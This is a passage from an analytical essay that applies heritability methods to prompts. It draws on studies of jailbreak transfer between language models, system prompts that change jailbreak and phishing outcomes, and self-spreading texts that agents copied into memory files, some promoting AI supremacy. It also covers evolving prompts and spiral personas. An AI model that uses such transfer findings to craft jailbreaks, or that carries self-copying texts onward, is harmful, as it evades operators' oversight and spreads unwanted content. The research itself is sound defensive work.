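Sample size explains some of the spread in heritability estimates. Blanquart and colleagues found that they needed at least 500 people for a reliable estimate. The Swiss study with the highest figure estimated heritability at about half, using 134 men whose viral loads were unusually stable. Hodcroft and colleagues point out that the estimate fell to around 11 per cent with a looser definition of stability and 404 men. Li and colleagues estimated 12 per cent in their small study, but the interval ran from almost zero to 48 per cent, which is compatible with nearly every other result.

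*Parent-offspring regression to estimate the heritability of an HIV-1 trait* reports that heritability estimates from Swiss patients depended strongly on how closely two viruses had to match to count as a transmission pair. In simulations, however, mixing up donor and recipient made little difference.

Timing is harder to deal with, because the virus keeps changing in both donor and recipient after transmission. Blanquart and colleagues cite data on 56 pairs in which the correlation was weaker the later the recipient's viral load was measured. Mitov and Stadler (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating the Heritability of Pathogen Traits*, attribute the disagreement over HIV partly to such differences between the life cycles of pathogens and sexually reproducing organisms, and partly to the models' limitations.

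Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the populations studied. A region with many viral subtypes has more viral variation, while a more varied human population adds to the non-viral part of the variance. For example, *Africa-specific human genetic variation near CHD1L associates with HIV-1 load* identifies a human variant that occurs only in populations of African descent. Each copy is associated with about half the viral load. The variant can't contribute to the variance in a study of people without African ancestry.

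### What carries over to prompts

All three methods could work for prompts, and two of them become simpler. A log with timestamps records the family tree and shows which host passed a note to which, so researchers don't have to infer transmission pairs from genetic similarity. The tree is useful when hosts reword what they pass on, since exact copies can just be grouped by text. With rewording, the choice between a drift model and a stabilising selection model matters again. If a host model tends to rewrite every note in the same style, related texts will lose their differences faster than drift predicts.

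A joint model suits a network with thousands of texts that have each reached only a few hosts. It would need one table of similarities between texts and another of similarities between host types. It could also estimate pairing variance with a third table, made by multiplying the corresponding entries of the first two.

The problem of adaptation also applies to prompts. Suppose hosts of type X leave four copies of any note and hosts of type Y leave two. X hosts rewrite all dates with the year first, and Y hosts rewrite them with the day first. The date format and the host type then each predict copying success perfectly, and using both is no better than using one, even though the format has no effect on copying.

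Assigning the rewritten notes to hosts at random solves this. Both formats then average three copies, and the apparent effect of the text disappears. If the year-first notes had adapted to X, they would do better there than in Y, and the difference would show up as pairing variance.

Müller and colleagues note that the ideal test of host factors in HIV infection would compare identical twins infected with different viruses, which is "clearly impossible". The nearest equivalent is animal research, and Hollingsworth and colleagues cite experiments in which strains of a related virus produced consistently different infections in macaques. For prompts, the crossed design includes the equivalent of the twin experiment.

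### Viral load is not fitness

A perfect estimate of the heritability of viral load would still not measure the heritability of the virus's fitness. A higher load makes each contact more likely to transmit the virus, but it also shortens the untreated infection. Bonhoeffer and colleagues multiply the two effects and find that total transmission over an infection peaks at an intermediate load of about 40,000 copies per millilitre, close to the average among patients.

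Fitness can be much less heritable than viral load when transmission peaks at an intermediate load. Suppose the viral and non-viral parts of the load are independent and normally distributed, the average load is at the optimum, and transmission falls with the square of the distance from the optimum on a logarithmic scale. A virus that raises the load then transmits as well as one that lowers it by the same amount, and the heritability of transmission is the square of the heritability of load. A heritability of 0.3 for load becomes 0.09 for transmission, and chance in who infects whom lowers it further.

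A researcher studying prompts could make the same mistake by measuring only how often a host repeats a note. A note that appears in every message may reach more hosts per hour, but an operator may also notice and delete it sooner. The researcher can avoid this mistake by measuring copying success over the whole time the note stays active.

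## How well a prompt's effect on one model predicts its effect on another

A prompt that copies itself well in one host type may not do so in an untested one. The *cross-host correlation* is the correlation, over many prompts, between their copying success in one host and in another. A value of 1 means that success in the two hosts rises and falls in step, while 0 means that success in one host does not help predict success in the other. Geneticists use a similar figure, the genetic correlation, to measure how far the same genes influence two traits.

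Here are invented copying counts for four prompts in two host types, M and N, drawn from a large collection:

| | In host type M | In host type N |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Prompt 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Prompt 4 | 2 | 4 |

The prompts average four copies in each host, with a variance of 2. Multiplying each prompt's difference from the average in M by its difference in N gives 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average to a covariance of 1. Dividing this by the variance gives a correlation of 0.5.

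The four effects in the analysis of variance explain where this number comes from. Within one host type, the overall mean and the host effect are the same for every prompt. Apart from chance, scores there differ only through prompt effects and pairing effects, so their variance is V_prompt + V_pair. A prompt takes its prompt effect to both hosts, but its pairing effects in two randomly chosen hosts are unrelated, so the covariance is V_prompt. If the variance is the same in each host,

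cross-host correlation = V_prompt / (V_prompt + V_pair)

The four prompts fit this pattern with V_prompt and V_pair both equal to 1.

The formula assumes a large collection of hosts. In the rank reversal table for J and K, the formula gives 0 because V_prompt is zero, but the correlation between X and Y is −1. When X and Y are the only host types, a prompt's pairing effects in the two have opposite signs, so a prompt that does better than predicted in one must do worse than predicted in the other. With 20 equally common types, the average covariance between two of them is V_prompt − V_pair/19, and the V_pair/19 correction hardly matters.

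The correlation also misses unequal variances. If N had ten times M's reach but otherwise responded to every prompt as M does, the correlation would be 1, but the differences between prompts would be ten times larger in N. On a count scale, that change in the size of the differences is pairing variance.

The correlation also leaves out variance from hosts and chance. To get the heritability of fitness, we multiply the correlation by the share of total variance that comes from prompts and prompt-host pairings together. If that share is a quarter, a cross-host correlation of 0.8 gives a heritability of 0.2.

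### Correcting for a limited number of runs

Researchers estimate each prompt's score from a limited number of runs, so the score includes sampling error. If a model complies with a prompt half the time, its success rate over 20 runs has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The errors in two hosts are independent, so on average they add nothing to the covariance, but they increase both variances. This pulls the measured correlation towards zero, so it would be below 1 even for two identical hosts.

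The psychologist Charles Spearman published a remedy in 1904:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the *reliabilities* of the two sets of scores, meaning the share of their variance that isn't sampling noise. To estimate a reliability, a researcher scores every prompt twice, once from the odd-numbered runs and once from the even-numbered ones, and correlates the two scores. Because this correlation, c, is for scores based on half the runs, the Spearman–Brown formula, ρ = 2c/(1 + c), is used to estimate the reliability of scores based on all of them. If the halves correlate at 0.90 on both hosts, each reliability is about 0.95, and a measured correlation of 0.78 between the hosts becomes 0.82 after correction.

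Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used this correction in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They checked it by training twelve models a second time from the same starting weights and with the same random settings, changing only how the processors divided the work. The average correlation between a model's scores and its repeat's was 0.945 before the correction and 0.9999 after. The correction does not remove errors that recur in both hosts, such as a scoring program misreading the same kind of answer every time.

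### Twin models

Chang and colleagues used language models to run something close to the ideal twin experiment, which Müller and colleagues thought was impossible for HIV. They measured whether a *jailbreak* worked on a model, rather than whether the model copied a prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model's safety training should make it refuse.

In *pretraining*, a model learns from a very large body of text. A shorter *post-training* stage then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. A number called a *seed* controls the random choices in both stages. Chang and colleagues used 25 data recipes, each a collection of text with its own rules for filtering and mixing. Three pretraining seeds per recipe gave 75 base models, each with a billion parameters. They then gave every base model the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order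 of the examples, which produced 150 models.

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, or about 9.6 million answers in all. A separate model, WildGuard, judged whether each answer was a refusal. A prompt's score on a model was the share of coherent answers that were not refusals. The average corrected correlations were:

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
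| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Prompts' effects agreed almost perfectly between two copies of one pretraining run. They agreed only slightly better between two models trained on the same data than between two trained on different data. This order was the same in all 25 data recipes.

The seed explains little of this. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same data, seed and starting weights. Small unpredictable differences in the processors' calculations were enough to make the runs diverge. Models built on these three runs correlated across runs at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for separate runs on this data recipe than to the 0.985 for models sharing a run. Rebuilding a model from its full recipe can therefore produce a new host type.

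### From correlations to variances

All the variance shares for prompts and pairings below are calculated from correlations reported by Chang and colleagues, who do not themselves divide the variation among prompts, hosts and pairings. The calculation assumes that the variance across prompts is the same in every model.

A prompt's effect on one model best predicts its effect on another when both are post-trained copies of the same pretraining run. The variation between prompts within a host consists of prompt variance and variance due to the particular pairing of prompt and host. Pairing accounts for about 2 per cent of this variation (1 − 0.984) when the hosts are post-trained copies of one run, 19 per cent when they are separate runs on the same data, and 22 per cent when they are runs on different data.

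The differences between successive correlations divide that 22 per cent further. Changing the data accounts for 3.2 points (0.811 − 0.779), changing the pretraining run for 17.3 and changing the post-training seed for 1.6. Chang and colleagues similarly divided a different quantity, the host variance, which is how much the models differ in their average non-refusal rate over all the prompts. They first corrected these averages for the judge's errors.

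| Source of the difference between models | Share of pairing variance | Share of variance in models' overall rates |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 49% |
| Base model (pretraining run) | 78% | 32% |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% |

The training data thus has more to do with how often prompts work on a model than with which prompts work. The percentages in the last column are imprecise, though. The 95 per cent interval for the data recipe runs from 12 to 70 per cent.

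We can also estimate how large these variances are next to chance. Reliabilities of about 0.945 and an average non-refusal rate near one half imply that a prompt's true rate has a variance of about 0.115 within a model. The models' overall rates have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, which is a variance of 0.0024. For a single answer, the shares are then roughly:

- 36 per cent from prompts
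- 10 per cent from pairings
- 1 per cent from hosts
- 53 per cent from chance

The equivalent of heritability is therefore about 0.36 for a single answer and about 0.72 for an average over 20 answers. Host variance is tiny here partly because all the models had the same size and safety training. It would be far larger in a network of agents with different tools.

### Good prompts stay good, but the best one changes

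Whether a correlation of 0.8 makes one model a fair guide to another depends on what someone wants to predict. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of the prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on a second. They scored the first model on answers not used to choose the prompts, so that lucky picks would not inflate its rate. When the second model came from a separate run with the same data, the prompts worked about 93 per cent as often as on the first.

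The 7 per cent drop makes the transfer look somewhat better than it was, because the judge counted even an average prompt as successful about half the time. The chosen prompts kept most of their lead over an average prompt, but if they almost always worked on the first model, losing 7 per cent of their success means they lost about 15 per cent of that lead.

Picking the single best option was much less dependable. A subset of 1,212 prompts combined 91 *templates*, reusable texts that wrap around a request, with 300 requests. The template that worked best on one model was also best on the other in 67 per cent of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27 per cent of pairs pretrained separately on the same data. Some of the disagreement is due to sampling, since each template was scored on only 5 to 24 prompts.

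Rank reversals between any two templates were common too:

| Lead on the first model | Reversed when the models share a run | Reversed in separate runs on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 points | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| More than 20 points | 0.05% | 8.9% |

These reversals remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. They matter more than the overall correlation for forecasting which of two self-copying prompts will take over after a model is replaced, because selection depends on which prompt scores higher.

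The same subset shows which differences between prompts carry over from one model to another. Some templates are strong on nearly every model, and some requests are hard for nearly every model to refuse, so any two models will agree to some extent. Chang and colleagues estimated each model's template and request averages and subtracted them, leaving how much better or worse a template worked with a particular request than the two averages predicted. After this subtraction, the gap between the correlation for models sharing a run and the correlation for models from separate runs on the same data rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

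A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so separate runs can correlate at no more than about 0.475 on this finer variation. More than half of the variation must therefore be pairing variance, compared with 19 per cent for the full set of prompts. If copying behaves the same way, an advantage from a small change of wording is less likely to carry over to a new model than a difference between two broad kinds of prompt.

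The pattern of successes and failures can identify a model's pretraining run. Chang and colleagues used it to match the two post-trained copies of each of the 75 runs, and every match was correct. A random set of 50 prompts was enough 98 per cent of the time. An operator could use a similar test to check whether two agents with different names run on the same base model. If they do, a prompt that spreads through one is likely to affect the other.

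### How far non-refusal stands in for copying

All 150 models are small and come from one family of pretraining runs. In models trained on the main data recipe, the gap between sharing and not sharing a run was 0.204 at 150 million parameters and 0.211 at 300 million, compared with 0.171 at a billion. The gap might shrink further in larger models, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Testing this would take a lot of computing, since Chang and colleagues cite work in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

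The judge, WildGuard, is a more immediate weakness because it counted many refusals as compliance. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 0.528, which an audit by two of the researchers reduced to 0.278. Such mistakes could inflate the correlation between models that share a run, because these models write nearly identical answers and the judge would mislabel them in the same way.

To check whether the judge, WildGuard, had created this gap, the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. With only three answers per prompt and no correction for noise, their labels gave correlations of 0.635 for models sharing a run and 0.479 for the others. WildGuard gave 0.773 and 0.570 on the same answers. With both sets of labels, the correlation for models from different runs was about three quarters of that for models sharing a run. WildGuard therefore probably didn't create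 the gap, but the gap's exact size is uncertain because only four models were tested.

Most importantly, not refusing a request is different from copying a prompt. It comes closest to the second of the five steps in a round of copying, in which the model acts on what it has read. The experiment did not test whether a host opens a file, writes out the text or sends it to anyone. It also used requests that safety training targets, while a self-copying note may be harmless. However, Chang and colleagues found a similar gap on 1,774 harmless prompts, where models sharing a run correlated at 0.985 and models from separate runs on the same data correlated at 0.849.

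### Models that represent text in similar ways

Part of the pairing variance comes from a signal related to refusal in a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt. Chang and colleagues measured this signal and, for each prompt, set its strength in one model to the strength it had in a model from a separate run. This moved the correlation between the two models' scores about halfway to the level of models sharing a run. Assigning the same strengths to the wrong prompts moved the scores further apart. This is causal evidence, but it covers only 12 directed pairs of models on one data recipe.

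Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar internal activity, using a more varied set of models. They tested 20 open models from three families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, on 10,329 jailbreak prompts with ten answers per prompt. To measure the similarity of two models, they recorded how each represented 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model, and measured how many of those neighbours the two models shared.

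For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, Angell and colleagues calculated how well a prompt's average score on the first model predicted whether it would succeed at least once on the second. Their measure is the probability that a random prompt that succeeded on the second model scored higher on the first than a random prompt that failed. It depends only on how the prompts rank by score, so differences between models in overall success rate do not distort it. The researchers then averaged the two directions for each pair, which left 190 comparisons.

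Transfer tended to be stronger between models with more similar representations. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity may be sufficient but not necessary for transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which is some reason to doubt that pairing variance occurs only in very small models.

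Models from one family often share training data or learn from one another's outputs, so some shared feature other than similarity could explain why prompts transfer between them. Angell and colleagues partly ruled this out by training models on the ordinary answers of a model from a different family. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair with the largest gain, and transfer between the two models improved in all three pairs they tried. If one company trains its model on another's outputs, the same process could raise the cross-host correlation between their agents.

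Angell and colleagues' results can't be converted directly into V_prompt and V_pair, because predicting success or failure differs from correlating two sets of averages. They do support using similarity between models to estimate how a prompt will do in an untested host, so the prompt's results in the most similar tested model should count for more than its average across all tested models.

### The same model with a different system prompt

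Changing the system prompt can make a large difference to how often jailbreaks succeed, even when the model stays the same. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, gave one small model 100 different system prompts and tested each version on more than 2,000 jailbreak prompts. The overall success rate ranged from 22 to 80 per cent across versions. With that many test prompts, chance can account for very little of the range, so almost all of it is host variance.

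A wide range of overall rates is compatible with any cross-host correlation, because the system prompts might have made every jailbreak more or less effective by a similar amount, or they might have changed which ones worked. Helm and colleagues do not report how closely the prompts' scores agreed from one system prompt to another, but a second part of their work gives some indirect evidence. They took 220 examples of a refusal from answers that models had already given and searched for the one that best protected the model when placed ahead of each test prompt. They ran this search for 21 system prompts, and 10 of the searches selected the same example. This is far more agreement than chance would produce, though the other 11 searches selected different examples from that one.

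Across 82 models, the choice of example depended more on the host. An example selected on one model helped another less the more their ordinary answers differed. Examples from the model with the most similar answers lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by 33 points on average, compared with 29 for examples from a model by the same provider. As in the twin experiment, a model's behavior was more useful to know than its origin.

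A clear reversal appears in Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, which tested how well models screen emails for *phishing*, messages that try to trick people into giving away passwords or other information. In one experiment, Litvak combined two system prompts with two wordings of the task, each either neutral or focused on security. The table gives the share of phishing emails that each combination blocked:

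| Model and system prompt | Neutral task wording | Security-focused task wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, neutral | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, security-focused | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, neutral | 45.1% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, security-focused | 97.8% | 93.1% |

Suppose we treat the task wording as the text under study and the system prompt as part of the host. On both models, the security-focused wording is then better with one system prompt and worse with the other. In the analysis of variance for the four Gemini 3 Flash averages, the system prompt accounts for 84 per cent of the variance, the pairing of wording and system prompt for 15 per cent, and the task wording for less than 0.1 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the shares are 80, 13.5 and 6.5 per cent.

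Litvak's result shows that a system prompt can reverse the order of two texts, but not how often this happens. Litvak tested only two wordings under two deliberately contrasting system prompts, so the shares would probably be quite different in a larger sample. Helm and colleagues searched with more system prompts and found more agreement, but they examined only one kind of text. A direct answer would require scoring many prompts under many system prompts and correlating the scores, as Chang and colleagues did for models.

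### Task prompts moved between models

People also improve prompts for ordinary work by trying variants on one model and keeping the best. This is selection on a single host model, and running the best prompt on another model tests how much of the gain carries over. Litvak developed three email-screening system prompts on Google's Gemini models, then ran them unchanged on 11 models from several companies.

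With the optimised instructions, eight of the 11 models blocked more phishing than their average under six general-purpose system prompts. GPT-4o-mini improved most, from 32.8 to 93.7 per cent. The three models that had already blocked the most, GPT-5.2 and two Claude models, blocked 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points less. Litvak suggests that the instructions focused these models on one warning sign, displacing the broader reasoning they already did well.

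These losses disappear if we also count wrongly blocked emails. GPT-5.2 blocked 51.7 per cent of legitimate emails under the general-purpose prompts, but only 2.0 per cent under its best optimised prompt. If we subtract the share of legitimate emails blocked from the share of phishing blocked, all 11 models improved with the optimised prompts, by about 30 to 72 points. If we count only the phishing blocked, the prompts transferred to eight models. A claim that a prompt works across models should therefore be stated with the outcome measured, just as a claim about pairing variance should be stated with the scale.

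The comparison favours the optimised prompts, because Litvak compared the best of three for each model with the average of six other prompts. Under their best optimised prompts, DeepSeek v3.2 still blocked 25.1 per cent of legitimate emails and Qwen3 235B blocked 43.3 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The gains were more fragile when the emails changed. The optimised prompts relied on a feature that 98.4 per cent of the legitimate test emails shared. With one of these prompts, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 per cent of 100 legitimate emails that lacked the feature, and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89 per cent. A prompt that carries over well between models can therefore still fail when other conditions change, such as its input.

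### What remains unmeasured

None of these four studies counted copies or gave the same model different sets of tools, so their figures don't provide a cross-host correlation for copying success. The way copying works suggests a tool that only extends a host's reach would not change the correlation, as in the example of M and N. The correlation with a host of type C, which can't send or share anything, is undefined because every prompt scores zero there.

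Giving agents different tools could lower the correlation sharply if those tools suit different prompts. Suppose one note asks readers to repeat it in the next file they write, and another asks them to include it in their next message to a colleague. If one agent can write files but not send messages, and a second can send messages but not write files, each note spreads from only one of the agents, even if both run the same model with the same system prompt. The correlation of 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run would not help predict this difference.

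## Experiments and observations on prompts that spread or are selected

Papadopoulos and colleagues counted the agents that took up a text and passed it on, whereas the studies of jailbreaks and task prompts scored how a model responds to a text. They simulated a coding team of six agents with 30 turns each. One agent began with a self-copying text that promoted a belief. Two of the beliefs were mostly benign (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the supremacy of AI over humans and of one country over the rest). An agent counted as a carrier if, at the end, its memory file clearly contained an argument for the belief.

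In the chains of paired agents, each agent had ten turns per meeting, and a text could go through up to 20 rounds of transmission. Some texts promoted a belief and others asked for a specific action.

### Which models passed the texts on

In the coding teams, the outcome depended on both the text and the model:

| Model | AI supremacy text | AI welfare text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | spread | spread |
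| Qwen 3.5 32B | spread | spread |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | spread | no trace in memory files |
| GPT-5.4 | did not spread | spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | did not spread | spread |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | did not spread | spread |

The harmful text did better than the benign one on DeepSeek V3.2, while the benign text did better on GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models. If the models differed only in how strongly they resist texts in general, the same text would do better on all of them. But this may not be a real rank reversal. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's result mainly to limited ability, and an agent that never wrote the belief into its memory file could still have passed it on by message.

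The same text can spread at very different rates on different models. In a simulated social network, one text passed a single hop about 60 per cent of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.4, and it failed on Claude Haiku 4.5. An ordinary computer program did part of the copying. If those rates held over many hops, exponential spread would need only two encounters per carrier on Gemini but more than 20 on GPT-5.4.

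The researchers also tested some texts on a different model from the one they had developed them on. Texts that asked for an action, developed on Haiku, usually worked on Gemini as well. Harmful beliefs developed on Gemini did not spread on Haiku. These results do not establish that success carries over from a resistant model to a susceptible one but not the reverse, because the two groups of texts also differed in content, and attempts to develop the harmful beliefs directly on Haiku failed too.

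A text's success in one host type did not reliably predict its success in another, even when both used the same model. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried six texts developed in the coding teams in the chains, where agents had different standing instructions and lost their conversation after each meeting. Two texts failed with the first recipient, one struggled to get past a few hops, and three lasted for ten, although the original belief came through weakly.

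### What single-model chains leave out

In each run that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe, all agents used the same model. Every copy therefore had the same host model as its parent, so host persistence with respect to the model was 1. The experiments show how a text does within each model, but not what happens when it moves from one model to another.

Suppose agents of model A pass a text on in 90 per cent of encounters and take it up 40 per cent of the time when another agent offers it, while agents of model B pass it on in 40 per cent of encounters and take it up 90 per cent of the time. In a chain of only A agents or only B agents, the text would spread at each step 36 per cent of the time. But it would spread from an A agent to a B agent 81 per cent of the time, and from a B agent to an A agent only 16 per cent of the time.

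If sending and uptake are independent, the single-model rates still predict long-run growth in a random mix. In an even mix of A and B, most new carriers are B agents, which rarely pass the text on, and the success rate per encounter settles at 36 per cent. The prediction fails if B agents accept messages from A agents less readily than those from other B agents, or if A agents reword the text in a way that only other A agents accept. Testing this would require mixed chains. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect beliefs to survive less well among more varied agents.

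### Texts that changed as they spread

A language model rewrote the texts in these experiments, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best, usually for about nine generations in the coding teams and up to 14 in the chains. The rewriting model was given the scores of earlier versions, so its changes were aimed at improvement, unlike random mutations. Such improvements belong to the transmission term in Price's equation, so a rise in copying success over these generations does not show how much of that success parent texts passed on.

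Luck also affected which texts the researchers kept. They scored each text in the chains on the best of a few short trials, then retested the promising ones over five hops. Many texts that did well over two hops no longer expressed the original belief in longer chains.

A separate experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues came closer to natural selection because it let the agents make any changes to the texts. It ran four action texts through 20 hops, and all four lasted to the end. Two accumulated changes. Altered versions of the other two also appeared but mostly died out, and most of the surviving copies matched the original.

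The researchers then compared the surviving versions in 50 new encounters each. For the two texts that had kept changing, some late versions spread better than the original. These versions contained changes that an agent had made and later agents had copied, so the result meets the requirements for heritable variation in fitness.

The evidence is still thin. With 50 encounters, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so two versions need to differ by about 20 points for the gap to be clearly more than chance. The top-scoring of several versions will also tend to look better than it is. To make the changes easier to follow, the researchers deleted the agents' other files between hops, so each text could persist only in a single file. They don't report testing the late versions on a second model.

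Selection also has little to act on in a host type where every text leaves almost no copies, because copying success there varies very little. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop texts against Haiku agents whose instructions warned them about self-spreading messages, none of more than 150 candidates spread beyond one hop.

### A market that selects prompts

Prompts can also evolve when they contain no request to be copied. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that agent's system prompt "with variation", and gave the result to a new agent, which inherited nothing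 else.

Each agent earned 100 units for submitting an answer. In one market, it was fined 500 units if the answer was wrong. The other market had no fine for errors but charged one unit for every *token* (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote. In a neutral condition without payments, the software removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. The rules and the agents' results were never shown to the agents, or to the model when it rewrote prompts.

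These are averages over ten runs of each condition:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. Agents that wrote more tended to be right more often, with a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Selection for short answers favoured prompts that told the agent not to show its working, and those prompts produced wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues found a similar correlation in all three conditions and attribute it to the model. The same market might have had little effect on accuracy with a model that can do this arithmetic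 without writing out the steps.

In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 points even though the software chose parents at random, which shows that a change in a population of prompts is not always due to selection. With only ten runs, this rise could be chance (p = 0.12 after correction for multiple tests), but the model may also tend to rewrite prompts in ways that encourage fuller working. That tendency would be another example of the transmission term in Price's equation.

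If rewriting by itself tends to raise accuracy, it would account for roughly 11 of the 57 points by which accuracy rose in the market with fines. This estimate assumes that each replacement has the same effect in that market, which had about 19 replacements per run, as in the neutral condition, which had about 48. In the market that charged for tokens, selection lowered accuracy even if rewriting tended to raise it.

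Pilgrim and colleagues did not test the evolved prompts on another model. An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which they describe, suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal. Agents played a donation game for ten generations, and the more successful half of each generation survived and gave advice to newcomers. Cooperation rose when the agents ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell when they ran GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. Because the experiment had no neutral condition, these differences could come from how each model writes new strategies rather than from selection.

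### Realised heritability

Breeders can also estimate heritability from the results of selection. Rearranging the breeder's equation gives the *realised heritability*:

realised heritability = R / S

Suppose agents average 40 per cent accuracy, the chosen parents average 80 per cent, and their offspring average 64 per cent. The selection differential (S) is then 40 points and the response (R) is 24 points, so the realised heritability (R/S) is 0.6.

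In a market like this one, the figure must be corrected for gains that come from rewriting itself. If rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents also gain 8 points, selection accounts for only 16 of the 24 points, and the realised heritability falls to 0.4.

Pilgrim and colleagues report no selection differentials, so this calculation can't be done from the paper alone. But they have published their code, data, prompts and transcripts, and they traced each lineage from its founder to the last round, so it should be possible to match parents with their offspring and compare their performance.

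To estimate heritability, an analyst should compare new agents with their parents rather than one round's average with the next. This is because most agents survive from one round to the next, and the population's average rises whenever a poor performer drops out, even before its replacement has answered anything. The estimate will also depend on how many rounds each score covers, since an agent is either right or wrong in any one round.

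The result would be a heritability of accuracy or of token use. In the market with fines, accuracy is a reasonable stand-in for fitness because an agent's profit depends only on accuracy. An agent breaks even there at 80 per cent. In the other market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The average agent in that market was still losing about 60 units per round at the end, so selection was probably still incomplete.

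An estimate from this archive would also apply only to Claude Sonnet 4.6. To extend it, a researcher could run the parents' and offspring's prompts on a second model and divide the response on that model by the selection differential on Sonnet. If selection on Sonnet produced a large response on Sonnet and almost none on the second model, the prompts' advantage would depend on the pairing of prompt and model. The experiment would be fairly easy, since the prompts already exist and the task is harmless arithmetic.

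The same calculation is harder for the self-copying texts. The late versions from the 20-hop chains show a response to selection, but Papadopoulos and colleagues don't report the selection differential that produced it. In their deliberate breeding, the response combines the effect of selection with the effect of the rewriting model's attempts to improve the texts.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tests inheritance in models that write out the program for building their own offspring. In three successive generations of 20 offspring, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. Each of the others had an error that stopped it from working. These errors greatly affected fitness but were not inherited, because the mutants had no offspring.

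The researchers then padded the program with comments, which the computer copies but never executes. One error in a comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's children and to all 20 offspring of one of them, but it should have no effect on fitness. For fitness to be heritable, the same change must survive copying and also alter the number of copies. The late versions in the 20-hop chains are the best candidates for such a change among these experiments, none of which estimates the heritability of fitness across different hosts.

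### Spiral personas

The spiral personas of 2025 spread among real users, but nobody assigned texts to models or recorded failures. According to *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, almost nothing like them appeared before January 2025, although GPT-4o had been available since May 2024. A few cases appeared early in the year, and the number of cases jumped at the start of April, shortly after an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. It fell in August, when OpenAI first withdrew the model. OpenAI restored the model within days, and some new cases continued to appear.

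The rise in April suggests that a change in the host set off the wave, but many of the seeds may have been new then too. The fall in August is easier to interpret because the seeds were still online. Lopez also believes that GPT-4o was almost the only model to produce such personas unprompted, though nearly any model would produce one for a user who was trying to get it.

Lopez found that most large models could sustain these personas, which seems to conflict with the unreliable transfers that *Persona self-replication experiment* describes. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* denies that any personality transfers between models.

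These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a second model may readily produce a persona that talks about spirals and its own awakening without reproducing the particular character the user knew. Lopez's informal trials of seeds on ChatGPT 5 support the claim that this general type of persona transfers. The evidence that a particular character transfers comes largely from users who strongly wanted to recognise their persona in the new model.

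Lopez's sample also favours successful moves, because it includes only personas that left a public trace, usually on Reddit. Suppose 100 users try to move a persona and 20 succeed. If half of the successful users post about it but only one in 20 of the others does, a reader will find ten reports of success and four of failure, which suggests a success rate of 71 per cent instead of 20.

The claim that GPT-4o started most cases has a related weakness. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* cites an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65 per cent of ChatGPT queries. At that rate it would have started most ChatGPT cases even if it were no more prone to spiral personas than OpenAI's other models. Lopez says it started the vast majority, which suggests a real difference, but gives no count. Together with the fall in August, this is fairly good evidence for a strong host effect, but the evidence that particular personas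 kept their character across models is much weaker.

The user is also part of the host. One commenter on Lopez's essay argues that people posted these texts because they believed they were helping a sentient being, and that any account of the spread must include such beliefs. A seed might therefore succeed with one user and fail with another even when both use the same model.

### Did distinct strains appear?

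In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas made predictions that could help show whether selection was acting on these personas. He expected distinct strains to emerge within about a year, each suited to a particular way of spreading. For example, some would maintain long private relationships with users, while others would die out quickly after a burst of public posting. If the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, he would take that as evidence against strong selection. If individual personas commonly spread in several ways at once, he would count that against the comparison with parasites.

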